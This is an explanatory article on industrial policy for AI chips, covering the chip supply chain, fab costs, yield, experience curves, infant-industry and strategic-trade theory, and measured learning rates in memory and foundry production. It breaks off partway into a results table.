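# Industrial policy for AI chips and national access to compute

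## How AI chips are made and how governments influence who has them

Industrial policy for AI chips is the use of subsidies, state investment, trade barriers and export restrictions to influence where these chips come from and who can use them. An AI chip is a processor built for the calculations used to train and run AI models, such as Nvidia's H200 or Huawei's Ascend series. Developers link thousands of these chips, which they own or rent, and the resulting processing capacity is usually called "compute". Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the world's stock of compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

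Governments have been involved in the chip industry almost from the beginning. The US military bought 72% of all integrated circuits sold in 1965, according to *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026). Manufacturing later moved to East Asia, and *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy* (Bown and Wang, 2024) reports that the US share of world capacity fell from 37% in 1990 to 12% in 2020. China set up a national chip investment fund in 2014. The United States passed the CHIPS Act in 2022, which provided $52 billion in subsidies and tax incentives, and it also restricts the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China. These policies raise the questions of whether protection and subsidies make a national chip industry learn faster and produce more, and how export controls and dependence on foreign suppliers determine which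 countries obtain large amounts of compute.

### From design to data centre

Engineers describe an AI chip's circuits in a hardware language, and electronic design automation (EDA) software turns the description into a layout of billions of transistors. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA together hold more than 85% of the EDA market, according to the industry analysts Kundojjala, Patel and Wong (2026) in *EDA Market Primer*. Synopsys and Cadence are American. Siemens EDA belongs to a German group that bought it in 2017, when it was the US firm Mentor Graphics. One Synopsys program has over 90% of the market for checking signal timing at advanced process nodes. (A node is a generation of manufacturing technology, named in nanometres, and a smaller number means denser and more efficient chips.) Manufacturers require particular checking tools before they accept a design, so a designer cannot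 simply switch to another vendor. Skipping the checks is risky because a failed design at the leading edge costs $50–100 million to redo and delays the product by six to twelve months.

Companies that own AI chip designs usually have no factories and are called "fabless". Nvidia is the largest of these in AI, and Epoch AI attributes over 60% of the world's AI compute to its chips. Google and Amazon, which design processors mainly for their own data centres, account for much of the rest.

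Chip production depends on machines from a few suppliers. Bown and Wang name five that dominate: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands. ASML has the strongest market position in the whole chain because it has 100% of the market for EUV lithography, which uses extreme ultraviolet light to print chip patterns. Makers of the most advanced chips cannot do without it. EUV machines are also scarce. Quartz (2026) reports that ASML sold 44 in 2024, only slightly more than the 40 or so it sold in 2021.

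Older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines still print most layers of every advanced chip, even at 3 nm, and ASML sold 131 immersion machines, the most capable DUV type, in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. A country that cannot buy EUV machines can still print fine patterns with DUV by exposing the same layer several times, but this adds steps and chances of error.

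The machines are in the factories of foundries, companies that manufacture chips to other firms' designs. Taiwan's TSMC took 75% of foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2026, ahead of South Korea's Samsung with 6% and China's SMIC with 5%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026). *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026), a forecast from the market researcher IDC, gives TSMC a share of 44% because it covers a wider market that includes companies manufacturing their own designs. Epoch AI estimates TSMC's share of advanced-node production at roughly 90%, which is the most relevant figure for AI chips.

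The foundry produces a die, a bare piece of silicon. On its own, it would spend much of its time waiting for data, because chips have gained speed much faster than memory has. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) finds that the 16-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while the rate at which they can fetch data from memory took well over three years to double. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed beside the processor, narrows that gap, and Nvidia has used it in data-centre chips since 2016. Three companies make practically all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), so South Korean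 companies supply more than four-fifths. China's CXMT has reached 10% of the market for DRAM, the broader family of memory that includes HBM, but does not appear in the HBM ranking. A shortage of HBM now holds back Chinese AI chips.

Advanced packaging connects a chip's logic dies to its memory stacks. Most AI chips use TSMC's CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate") process, which places the dies and stacks side by side on a slab of silicon with very fine wiring. In June 2025 DIGITIMES forecast world capacity of 1.3 million wafers for 2026, with 28% of it in "CoWoS-like" processes, which would leave about 72% for TSMC's own process. DIGITIMES also considered a shortage in 2026 unlikely, but TSMC has since raised its target to 125,000 wafers a month, or 1.5 million a year, and packaging is still in short supply.

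The limit on the world's output of AI chips shifts among these inputs from year to year. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of all CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic production. Most of the remaining logic went into phones and ordinary computers, whose makers AI firms could in principle outbid, but there was no comparable reserve of packaging or memory. By April 2026, however, TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) described 3 nm wafers as scarce too. A government that pays only for a logic factory may therefore find that another input still limits the output of AI chips.

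Contract manufacturers such as Taiwan's Foxconn and Quanta, and brands such as Dell, build the finished chips into servers by mounting them on boards with networking and cooling. This work needs far less specialised equipment than the earlier steps. Most servers then go to hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres. Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate does not cover every owner, and it compares different chips by their top speed at 8-bit arithmetic, which is only a rough guide to their practical usefulness.

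A country's power to stop the others depends not only on its market share but also on what buyers can substitute and how soon the loss would hurt them. A ban on new EUV machines would leave the installed ones running, at least for a time, but those machines need parts and engineers. As some indication of how much, ASML made €8.2 billion of its €32.7 billion in 2025 sales from servicing and upgrading systems that customers already had. Withdrawing design software would stop the next chip but leave the current one in production, while losing a cloud account takes effect the same day. Suppliers also depend on buyers, since a monopoly on EUV machines is worth little without a customer who can use them. Asia Times' *ASML as the last polite monopolist* (2026), an opinion piece, argues on this ground that ASML could not replace TSMC with a group of newcomers.

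### Why a factory costs tens of billions of dollars

Bown and Wang put the cost of a leading-edge factory, or "fab", at more than $20 billion. According to Tom's Hardware's *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab*, the consultancy IBS expects a 2 nm fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month to cost about $28 billion, compared with $20 billion for a 3 nm fab of similar size, and attributes the increase to the larger number of EUV machines. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* gives $16 billion at 5 nm and $28–30 billion at 2 nm for the same monthly capacity. It gives another reason for the increase, which is that manufacturers used to carry over 60–70% of their equipment from one node to the next, but the latest generation's redesigned transistors make much of the old equipment useless. Lapedus, in *Foundryecosystem Report*, thinks even $28–30 billion is too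 low and suggests $55 billion or more. Company announcements are a poor guide to the cost of one fab because they combine different things. TSMC's $165 billion for Arizona, for example, covers six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre.

Machines account for 70–80% of the cost of a chip plant, according to figures in Quartz. The latest lithography system costs about $380 million, roughly twice as much as the previous generation. The building is expensive too, because the air in the most advanced plants may hold no more than ten particles per cubic metre, the foundations must keep vibration away from tools that draw lines a few nanometres wide, and an average plant uses ten million gallons of ultra-pure water a day.

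Since a few firms sell the same machines to everyone, equipment explains little of the difference in cost between countries. McKinsey Global Institute's *Semiconductors etching the new map of strategic supply* compares identical fabs for 28 nm chips, a much older node than AI chips use. Labour is less than 10% of the cost of a wafer in Taiwan, yet it accounts for about half of the cost gap between Taiwan and the United States. Construction explains another 30–40%, because the building costs at least twice as much in the United States or Europe, and production there typically starts more than 24 months after construction begins, compared with 12 to 16 months in Taiwan or China. In McKinsey's model, a subsidy worth about half the investment, which Germany gave one recent project, lowers the cost of a wafer there from $4,000 to $3,000, close to the cost in Taiwan.

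A new chipmaker still has to compete with companies that have fully depreciated their equipment and spent years increasing the share of working chips on each wafer. The higher yield is harder to buy than the equipment.

### Yield and the experience curve

Yield is the share of manufactured chips that work. A higher yield lowers the cost of each working chip, because a foundry spends the same on a wafer however many of its chips work. IBS expects a 2 nm wafer to cost about $30,000. If the wafer has room for 60 large chips, a 40% yield gives 24 working chips at $1,250 each, and an 80% yield gives 48 at $625 each.

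Yields on a new process start low because a wafer goes through hundreds of steps and small error rates compound. If each of 500 steps left 99.9% of the dies unharmed, 61% would survive. At 99.5% per step, only 8% would. Manufacturers also don't yet know which steps have the highest error rates.

Defects ruin a larger share of large chips than of small ones. In the simplest textbook model, defects land on the wafer at random, and a die of area A has none with probability e^(−AD), where D is the number of defects per unit of area. With one defect for every two square centimetres, a phone chip with a 1 cm² die has a yield of 61%, while an AI chip with an 8 cm² die has a yield below 2%. With a fifth as many defects, the yields are 90% and 45%. Actual losses are smaller because designers put spare cores on a chip and switch off the faulty ones, but larger dies still have lower yields. Del Sozzo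 and colleagues mention higher yield as one of the benefits of Nvidia's decision in 2024 to build its processors from more than one die. The other reason was that a single die had nearly reached the largest area a lithography machine can print at once.

Engineers raise yields by running the line, looking for small deviations and adjusting the process. Goldberg and colleagues stress that much of this knowledge comes only from practice, and that TSMC learns faster by working on problems with its customers and equipment suppliers. Samsung illustrates how little the machines alone determine a chipmaker's success. It also runs a 2 nm process, but Counterpoint Research identifies its yield as the obstacle to new orders, and its share of the foundry market has fallen from 10% in mid-2024 to 6%. Asia Times makes the same point with a longer list of firms, including IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments,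 that could buy the same equipment as TSMC but still dropped out of leading-edge manufacturing. Firms leave a business for many reasons, so the list is at most weak evidence for this point.

Economists summarise this kind of improvement in the experience curve, the regular fall in unit cost as a producer's cumulative output grows:

c(H) = c₁ × H^(−b)

Here H is the number of units the producer has made so far, c₁ is the cost of the first unit, c(H) is the cost of the latest one, and b measures how steeply cost falls. When cumulative output doubles from H to 2H, cost changes by the factor

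c(2H) / c(H) = (2H)^(−b) / H^(−b) = 2^(−b)

H has dropped out, so every doubling of cumulative output cuts unit cost by the same percentage. That percentage is the learning rate, 1 − 2^(−b). With b = 0.322, 2^(−0.322) is 0.80 and the learning rate is 20%, the figure Bown and Wang cite from a classic study of memory chips. If the first unit costs 100, the second costs 80, the fourth 64 and the eighth about 51. After ten doublings, or 1,024 units, the cost is below 11, so a newcomer's first unit costs more than nine times as much as the incumbent's latest.

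The formula leaves several things open. Rising yield can lower costs only until it reaches 100%; after that, savings have to come from faster machines, cheaper materials or fewer steps. It is also unclear how much of H carries over when a foundry moves to a new node. Goldberg and colleagues find that experience with one technology lowers costs in others at the same foundry, so H does not reset to zero. Engineers, suppliers or customers may also carry lessons from one firm to another, so that the second firm's costs fall because of the first firm's experience. The case for subsidy depends heavily on how large these learning spillovers are and whether they cross national borders.

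### What governments can do, and to what end

A grant is money towards the cost of a plant. The US Commerce Department awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion for Arizona and Intel up to $7.86 billion for sites in four states. A tax credit lets a company subtract part of its investment from its tax bill, so the state pays only if the company builds. State equity makes the government a part-owner. China has used it through its national "Big Fund", which has raised tens of billions of dollars. A tariff is a tax on imported chips that shelters domestic producers at the expense of domestic buyers. A purchasing mandate requires buyers, often state-backed ones, to choose domestic chips. An export control affects other countries' industries by requiring a government licence before specified goods, software or technology go to certain places or users.

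Ministers tend to justify all of these policies as serving "sovereignty" or "leadership" in AI, terms that cover three different goals: making chips at home, owning compute at home, and being able to use compute wherever it is located. A country can achieve one without the others. American companies own most of the world's AI compute, but they get the processors largely from Taiwan. OpenAI and Anthropic train some of the most capable models, and according to Epoch AI they depend almost entirely on hyperscalers for their compute. Renting has worked well for them so far, but they rent from companies under the same government as themselves. Foreign customers also face the risk that the provider's government may forbid the rental.

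"Owning at home" also combines two conditions, domestic location and domestic ownership, but a data centre can be in one country and belong to a company from another. The 71% held by five American firms is counted by owner, so it does not show where the machines are or whose courts could seize them.

The tools do not serve the three goals equally, and some advance one goal at the expense of another. A grant for a fab does not keep its chips in the country, because the foundry will sell them to whoever ordered them. A tariff or purchasing mandate may bring domestic chipmakers more orders, and so more experience, but it leaves the country's AI developers with more expensive or slower processors. The Chinese government has this problem now. It has pushed the country's data centres towards domestic chips, and local makers' share has risen. But it also wants its AI companies to compete abroad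 with rivals who can buy whatever Nvidia sells, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* notes.

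## What economic theory says about protecting an industry that learns

The infant-industry argument, which goes back to Alexander Hamilton and Friedrich List, is the oldest economic case for supporting a young industry against foreign competition. It assumes that a producer's unit cost falls as it gains experience, so a newcomer starts with higher costs than its foreign rivals and loses money at their prices. It also assumes that the newcomer could match its rivals with enough experience, that private investors will not pay for that experience even though the country would gain more than it cost, and that the government can choose the right industry, pay for its early losses and then stop. The experience curve supports only the premise that unit costs fall with experience, and the argument fails if any of the others is false.

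Mill, in *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), accepted the argument as the only purely economic defence of a protective tariff. He wrote that one country often leads another only because it started sooner. But he wanted "good ground of assurance" that the industry would eventually manage without help, a requirement economists call the Mill test. He also wanted the tariff to have a fixed term and to fall towards the end of it. Charles Bastable later added that the gains must exceed the cost of the support. Ravikumar, Riezman and Zhang (2025), in *Private Information and Optimal Infant Industry Protection*, state the Bastable test with discounting, so that later gains count for less. An industry that survives but never repays what the country spent on it passes the Mill test but fails the Bastable test.

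### The cost of catching up

Suppose the learning rate is 20% and the first unit costs 100. An incumbent that has made 64 units has doubled its output six times, so its latest unit costs 100 × 0.8⁶, or about 26. Suppose also that competition keeps the world price at that level. An entrant's total cost for its own first 64 units is the area under the experience curve:

∫₀⁶⁴ 100 × H^(−0.322) dH = 100 × 64^0.678 / 0.678 ≈ 2,470

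It sells those units for 64 × 26.2, or about 1,680, and so loses about 800. (Adding up the units one at a time, without the integral, gives about 715.)

If the price stays at 26, the loss is an investment, because the entrant's costs keep falling after the 64th unit. Ignoring interest, it earns back the 800 by about the 214th unit. If the interest rate were 7% a year and the gains came ten years after the losses, the gains would have to be nearly twice as large as the losses to break even.

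The price is unlikely to stay at 26, because the incumbent is still producing and learning. Suppose the incumbent makes one unit for each of the entrant's and lowers its price as its cost falls. By the time the entrant has made 64 units, the incumbent has made 128 and its cost is 21. The entrant has lost about 990, and its cost is still 25% higher than the incumbent's. The gap narrows with further output but never closes. If the incumbent makes four units for each of the entrant's, the entrant's cost stays at least 56% higher.

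An entrant on the same learning curve as a rival that never stops learning therefore fails the Mill test. To pass, it needs some other advantage, such as cheaper labour or access to the incumbent's know-how, or the incumbent has to run out of things to learn. That happens on old process nodes, where yields are close to their ceiling. At the frontier, the incumbent moves on to a new node and carries over part of its experience, so a newcomer has a much harder time catching up.

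### Who should pay for the losses

If the entrant keeps all the benefits of its learning, its owners and lenders should bear the 800. Companies lose money for years on new products and borrow against the profits they expect later. If those profits would not repay the loan, the learning is not worth its cost, unless it also benefits others.

A firm in this position also does not need a subsidy to produce enough. *Market Access and International Competition* (Baldwin and Krugman, 1986) explains a result by the economist Michael Spence. Each unit a firm makes lowers the cost of all its later units, so the true cost of a unit is its production cost minus those savings. Ignoring interest, this true cost is the same for every unit and equals the production cost of the last unit the firm will make. A firm that plans to make 64 units will therefore price even the first, which costs 100 to produce,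 as if it cost 26. Spence's result holds at any learning rate. In the model of Ravikumar and colleagues, the case for intervention also disappears when the industry's output brings no benefit to anyone outside it.

The argument therefore requires a reason why the country gains more than the investor. In *The Principles of Political Economy*, a later book with the same title as Mill's, Sidgwick wrote that the community may recover the cost of starting an industry even though no private capitalist could expect to.

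Learning spillovers are the usual reason. Economists call learning "internal" if the firm keeps it and "external" if other firms benefit. Suppose our entrant spends 800 on learning, and a second domestic firm then hires its engineers and starts production at a cost of 26. Competition keeps the price at 26, so the entrant never recovers the 800. Investors who foresee this will wait for somebody else to go first. Mill had the same problem in mind when he wrote that private speculators could not be expected to ruin themselves to benefit their successors.

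How far learning spreads depends on what a firm has learned. Krugman (1984), in *The U.S. Response to Foreign Industrial Targeting*, thought that production know-how in chips hardly spread, even between plants of one company. Chip designs spread everywhere, because a rival in any country can open a chip and study its layout. The general skill of developing new products spreads when engineers change jobs, so it tends to stay in places like Silicon Valley. On this account, only this last skill gives a government a good reason to want the industry at home. Chipmakers already profit from their own production know-how, and a country can copy designs without hosting the firms that made them.

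Krugman admitted that his division was an oversimplification, and Goldberg and colleagues now estimate that production learning crosses borders substantially. If they are right, the case for a worldwide subsidy is stronger than Krugman thought, but the case for a purely national subsidy is no stronger, because foreign rivals share the benefit.

Even large domestic spillovers are not enough by themselves to justify protection. Melitz (2005), in *When and how should infant industries be protected?*, considers a case very favourable to protection, in which domestic firms learn everything from one another and foreign firms learn nothing from them. He shows that the cost of learning is a fixed sum, the area between the experience curve and the industry's eventual cost. In our example, that is the 800 if learning stops at 64 units. He compares this sum with buyers' gains from a mature domestic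 industry. If the domestic product ends up identical to the import and no cheaper, they gain nothing, and the country has spent 800 to make something it could already import at 26. Support passes the Bastable test only if domestic costs eventually fall well below foreign ones, buyers value having a different product, or support brings a benefit that his model omits. This is a serious difficulty for memory chips, since Bown and Wang describe Samsung's and Micron's products as largely interchangeable.

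Weak capital markets are another reason given for protection. Lenders cannot repossess an engineer's know-how, and chip prices are volatile enough to deter them. Baldwin and Krugman mention that memory prices fell by a factor of ten and then tripled within a year and a half in the mid-1980s. Japanese chipmakers of that period belonged to business groups that included a large bank, which, according to Bown and Wang, let them expand during downturns when American firms could not. But a bank may also refuse a loan because the project is bad, and it isn't obvious that a ministry would judge better. If lending is the problem, a public loan or guarantee addresses it directly, while a tariff raises the price for every buyer of chips without changing how banks lend.

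The argument for protecting an industry to secure supply does not depend on learning. A chip buyer chooses the cheapest supplier and gives little weight to the risk to the whole economy if everyone's supplier is on the same island. Goldberg and colleagues point out that a government may therefore want to spread production out even where firms keep all of their learning to themselves. Mill made a similar exception for England's Navigation Laws, which reserved trade for English ships so that the navy would have trained sailors. He thought the laws were probably bad for the economy but worth having until English shipping became competitive and no longer needed them.

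A plant kept for security is a form of insurance, so it need not pass the Mill test, but its cost still has to be reasonable. If a disruption has a 2% chance of happening each year and the plant would prevent $100 billion of damage, the plant is worth about $2 billion a year, or somewhat more to a cautious government. It is worth much less if the same crisis would stop it from working. For example, a logic fab that depends on Taiwanese packaging would not replace Taiwan as a source of AI chips.

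### Closing the home market in order to export

The remaining reason is market power. In the example above, competition held the price at cost, but in an industry with room for only a few firms, the survivors can earn unusually high profits, and a government may try to make sure they are its own. Krugman showed how import protection could achieve this and even turn a domestic firm into an exporter.

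His example has two countries, each with one firm that could develop a new product, "digital widgets". Development costs $7 million, and production after that costs nothing. In each country, buyers purchase 6 − p million widgets at a price of p dollars. If both firms enter and trade is free, the price is $2 and each firm sells 4 million widgets, making a profit of $1 million after development costs. The widgets are worth $8 million more to each country's buyers than they pay for them, so each country gains $9 million in total.

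Now the home government bans imports. If both firms still entered, the home firm would sell 3 million widgets at $3 in its protected market and 2 million at $2 abroad, for a profit of $6 million. The foreign firm would sell only 2 million at $2 and lose $3 million, so it stays out. The home firm then supplies both countries at $3 and earns $11 million. Home buyers pay more, so their gain falls to $4.5 million, but the country's total rises from $9 million to $15.5 million.

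This argument differs from the infant-industry argument because the learning, or here the development cost, is entirely internal to the firm, and the home firm exports from the beginning, without an initial period of weakness. The expectation of protection is enough to produce this result because it deters the foreign firm from investing. A learning curve can take the place of the development cost. A firm with a guaranteed home market knows it will move further down the curve, so it can charge less abroad.

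The result depends on the foreign firm not having invested yet. If it has already spent its $7 million, it loses nothing more by staying, and the ban raises the home country's total only to $10.5 million. Nvidia and TSMC have already invested in their current products, so a country that closes its market to them could at most influence their investment in later generations.

Krugman himself gave several reasons for caution. The best policy depends on numbers that no government has, such as the rival's costs, and on how firms compete. If firms set prices rather than quantities, the best policy may be to tax exports instead of subsidising them. Firms can also act before governments do. Boeing was then publicising its plans for a 150-seat aircraft to discourage European governments from financing a rival. Krugman also looked for industries that had earned high profits after governments targeted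 them, and found none. Japanese memory makers had won market share but had to fight a price war to do it. When Baldwin and Krugman simulated that industry, they found that Japan's closed market created exporters but left the country worse off.

Exports do not prove that an industry has learned. Jagdish Bhagwati describes a domestic monopolist that uses a tariff to charge a high price at home and sells its surplus abroad at the lower world price. It starts exporting because of the tariff, though its costs have not changed.

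### Retaliation, subsidy races and leaks

The other country can close its market too. Each firm then sells 3 million widgets at $3 at home and nothing abroad, which gives it a profit of $2 million and its country a total of $6.5 million. The home country's total gain under each combination, in millions of dollars, is:

| | Other country's market open | Other country's market closed |
|---|---|---|
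| Home market open | 9 | 4.5 |
| Home market closed | 15.5 | 6.5 |

Each country does better by closing its market, whatever the other does. But when both close, each gets 6.5 instead of the 9 it would get if both stayed open, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

Subsidies can produce the same trap. Krugman (1987), in *Is Free Trade Passé?*, imagines an aircraft that Boeing and Airbus could each build for sale to third countries. A firm that builds it alone earns 100, but if both build it, each loses 5. Boeing has a head start and would normally get the market. But if Europe promises Airbus a subsidy of 10 to build the aircraft regardless of what Boeing does, Airbus will build it and Boeing will stay out. Airbus then earns 110, of which 10 comes from European taxpayers and 100 would otherwise have gone to Boeing. If America makes Boeing the same promise, however, both firms build. Each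 shows a profit of 5 after its subsidy of 10, so each country loses 5.

If chipmakers in one country learn from those in another, the two governments' subsidies can reinforce each other, because each lowers costs in both countries. In a talk summarised in Balsinde's *Industrial Policy in the Global Economy*, Goldberg said that China's subsidies in shipbuilding, a mature industry, mostly took business from Japan and South Korea, while subsidies in newer industries such as electric vehicles and semiconductors can also lower costs elsewhere. Domestic-content rules weaken this effect by keeping more of the learning at home. For chips, Goldberg and colleagues leave open whether one country's subsidies raise or lower the value of another's.

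A subsidy can benefit the world without benefiting the country that pays for it. As Krugman notes, if new firms can easily enter a subsidised industry, competition passes the subsidy on to buyers everywhere as lower prices. The main buyers of AI chips are American hyperscalers, so a European or Asian government could end up subsidising them. If entry is difficult, the firm keeps the subsidy as profit for its owners, who may be foreign. American grants to TSMC for its Arizona plants may make supply more secure, but they don't move the foundry's profits to an American company. Subsidised chipmakers also hire engineers away from other industries, where their work may have produced spillovers too.

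### Subsidy, tariff or quota

For a government that still wants to support its chipmakers, a production subsidy is the best tool in principle because it helps the producer without raising the price of imports. Melitz finds that, ignoring interest, the right subsidy on each unit is the difference between the current cost of making it and the industry's eventual unit cost. In the example, the subsidy would be 74 on the first unit, 38 on the fourth, 15 on the sixteenth and nothing from the 64th on.

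A tariff raises the price of imported chips, so the country's own AI developers pay more. It is also useless if the domestic chip is at first too expensive for anyone to buy, even if no imports were available.

In practice governments find it difficult to adjust support every few months, so Melitz considers quotas, which limit the quantity of imports. Suppose the government fixes the quota at the amount the country would import once its own industry had matured. At first domestic chips are expensive, buyers want many more imports than the quota allows, and the protection is strong. As domestic costs fall, buyers switch to domestic chips and the quota matters less, until it stops having any effect just when learning ends. A fixed tariff cannot do this, since a rate high enough for the early years is too high later. In his model some fixed quota always does better than any fixed tariff, and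 it can do better than a fixed subsidy. The quota also requires less information, because the government has to know the eventual domestic cost, the foreign cost and the demand, but not how quickly the industry will learn.

The comparison's assumptions fit AI chips badly. Melitz assumes many competing firms, and he acknowledges that a quota removes some of the pressure on firms with market power. A foundry with no domestic rival could raise its prices under a quota without losing sales to imports. His model also holds demand constant, but demand for AI chips is growing so fast that a quota fixed at today's import volume would probably become more restrictive.

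### Getting support to end

All of these policies benefit a few firms, which then want them to continue. Those firms know a lot about the policy, while the costs are spread over taxpayers and chip buyers who hardly notice them. Krugman cites American protection for sugar and lumber as a warning, and defends free trade mainly as a simple rule that helps governments resist pressure from such firms. He does not claim that free trade is always the best policy in theory.

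The firms also know their own costs, and the agency that supports them usually does not. A chipmaker whose yield has improved has a reason to hide this if reporting it would end its subsidy. Ravikumar and colleagues work out the best policy for this situation. In their model, an industry has high costs until it catches up with foreign producers at some random moment, which is likely to come sooner the more the industry produces. If the government could observe this moment, it would support a constant level of output until then, and the industry would eventually succeed. Because only the industry can observe it, the government has to pay a reward for an honest report of success, and the reward has to be larger for an early report than for a late one. Support therefore starts high and declines, even if the industry's costs are still high.

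Some industries never catch up under this policy, so the best available policy can fail the Mill test. Supporting a chipmaker that later failed was therefore not necessarily a mistake. But the model also assumes that the government commits to the whole schedule at the start and keeps to it. That assumption is least plausible where ministers have justified the support on national security grounds, because a chipmaker can then ask for more money without promising ever to become competitive.

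## Measured learning rates in chip production

Whether support for a chipmaker repays its cost depends on how fast unit costs fall with output and on how much of the benefit goes to other firms. For many years economists had no estimate of the benefit to other firms and only a rough one of the fall in costs, which they commonly put at 28% with each doubling of output. Baldwin and Krugman used this figure in their simulation of the Japanese memory industry. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, traced it back through a 1983 government report to a magazine article and a Commerce Department study. That study compared the average price of integrated circuits with total output between 1964 and 1975, without controlling for anything else.

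### Memory chips, 1974–1992

Irwin and Klenow used quarterly data on 32 firms and seven generations of DRAM, from 4-kilobit to 16-megabit chips. The data contain each firm's shipments and the market price, but not the firms' costs. They therefore had to infer costs from prices, and prices also fall when competitors arrive. Their model separates the two effects:

p × (1 − s/ε) = c*

Here p is the price, s is the firm's market share, and ε is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises 1%, assumed to be 1.8. As in Spence's result, the firm's true cost, c*, is its production cost minus the savings on later units. A monopolist would charge 2.25 times c*, while a firm with a 10% share would charge 1.06 times c*, so the price could fall by more than half without any learning.

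"Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry" (1994) measures spillovers by counting each unit made by another firm as a fraction of a unit the firm made itself, with separate fractions for firms in the same country and foreign firms. Costs fell by an average of 20% with each doubling of this combined experience. The fractions averaged 0.28 for domestic firms and 0.32 for foreign ones, so a firm learned over three times as much from a unit it made itself as from a unit made by another firm. But the rest of the world had typically made more than three times as many chips as any one firm, so in total a firm gained more experience from other firms' production than from its own.

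Firms learned no more from their compatriots than from foreigners, although for two of the eight chip types the data were too imprecise to tell. Japanese firms also learned no faster than the others, though many people at the time attributed Japan's success to faster learning. Irwin and Klenow concluded that spillovers gave governments no clear reason to favour domestic firms. In *Sematech* (1996), they accepted that spillovers might justify public support for research on chip manufacturing.

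Experience with one generation of DRAM helped with the next in only two of seven cases. Seven new firms entered successfully at the 64-kilobit generation, while five left. A newcomer that cannot catch up on an existing product may therefore have a better chance when the product changes. This also limits what a subsidy can achieve, because a one-generation lead lasts only three to five years.

The 20% average is uncertain because time and cumulative output rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate. When Irwin and Klenow allowed costs to change with time as well as with experience, the average fell only to 18%, but the rate for the 1-megabit chip dropped from 18% to 1% and the rate for the 4-megabit chip rose from 19% to 32%. If a firm's cumulative output doubles every two years and better machines from its suppliers cut its costs by 10% a year, its costs will fall 19% per doubling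 even if its own engineers learn nothing.

The spillover fractions had very large margins of error in the full model. The precise figures come from a simplified version that Irwin and Klenow say may overstate spillovers.

Government policy can also distort cost estimates based on prices. In 1986 the United States pressed Japan into an agreement that led Japanese firms to cut production. In Irwin and Klenow's estimates, the effect looks like a 25% increase in Japanese costs for two generations of chips, although no factory had become less efficient. Irwin and Klenow could allow for the agreement because they knew its date. A price war or an undisclosed subsidy would be harder to detect.

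Another study of DRAM, *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, finds smaller learning effects once it accounts for firms making several products at once. It also finds that firms learn fastest early in a product's life.

### What factories learn

Factory records show learning more directly than prices do. Irwin and Klenow report that up to 90% of a new memory chip's early output could be defective, and that experience could bring this below 10%. In *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies*, Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996) compared eight production processes for 4-megabit DRAM, using data that Berkeley researchers had collected from chip factories around the world. They assumed that every wafer cost $1,000, so a chip would cost about $15 if every chip on the wafer worked. Low yield added almost $14 per chip to one early producer's costs,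 compared with the best producer at the time. The differences had narrowed after three years but had not disappeared.

Factories that started with many defects had great difficulty catching up, especially on the most advanced processes. But starting late usually cost a firm more than starting with many defects, because the price of a new memory chip fell so quickly. Firms therefore had a reason to begin production before they fully understood a process.

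Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that yields improved because engineers deliberately worked on them, not automatically as firms made more chips. Firms lost some knowledge when they moved a process from the plant that developed it to the one that would use it. They did better when the two plants were close together and had the same equipment. Introducing a new process also slowed learning on existing ones because it took engineers away from them.

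Chipmakers copy equipment closely because they do not fully understand why a process works. At a workshop reported in the National Research Council's *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002), Mowery described Intel's "copy exactly" policy, under which a new plant reproduces even the length of the pipes in the old one. IBM's engineers in Germany and Vermont instead regularly compared the defects in their memory chips, and they reported that a breakthrough at one plant quickly reached the others. Production know-how can therefore spread between a firm's plants, but this takes deliberate effort.

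A production subsidy will therefore not help a chipmaker learn much if the firm lacks engineers who can find the causes of defects. Opening several plants at once may slow learning by spreading those engineers too thinly. The factory studies also suggest that measured learning rates partly reflect added engineering effort. Firms that expand output usually put more engineers on the process too, but price studies attribute the whole improvement to output.

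### Foundry prices, 2004–2019

Most AI chips come from foundries, and the main evidence on how foundries learn comes from the February 2026 version of the study by Goldberg and colleagues. It uses 17,089 responses to a quarterly survey of fabless companies between 2004 and 2019, covering about a fifth of the wafers that such companies bought worldwide. Respondents reported the wafers' price, quantity and technical features, and the foundry's country but not its name. The study therefore treats each country as a single supplier. It treats each combination of wafer size and line width as a separate technology.

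The study models the cost of a wafer as

c = F × z^β × w^κ × H^γ

where z measures the wafer's complexity, w is the local manufacturing wage and H is experience. F combines fixed differences between countries, differences between technologies, and changes over time that affect everyone, such as the price of materials. The exponent γ is the −b of the ordinary experience curve, so the learning rate is 1 − 2^γ. Experience has three sources:

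H = 1 + own output + α × other products + µ × foreign output

"Own output" is everything the supplier has already made with the same technology. "Other products" is its past output with all other technologies, and "foreign output" is what suppliers in other countries have made with the same technology. The parameters α and µ measure how much a unit of the other two counts compared with a unit of own output.

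Like Irwin and Klenow, Goldberg and colleagues infer costs from prices with a model of competition. They assume that learning has practically ended by the last quarter of the data, estimate costs for that quarter, and work backwards. They then estimate the learning rate three times, adding one source of experience each time:

| Experience included | γ | α | µ | Learning rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
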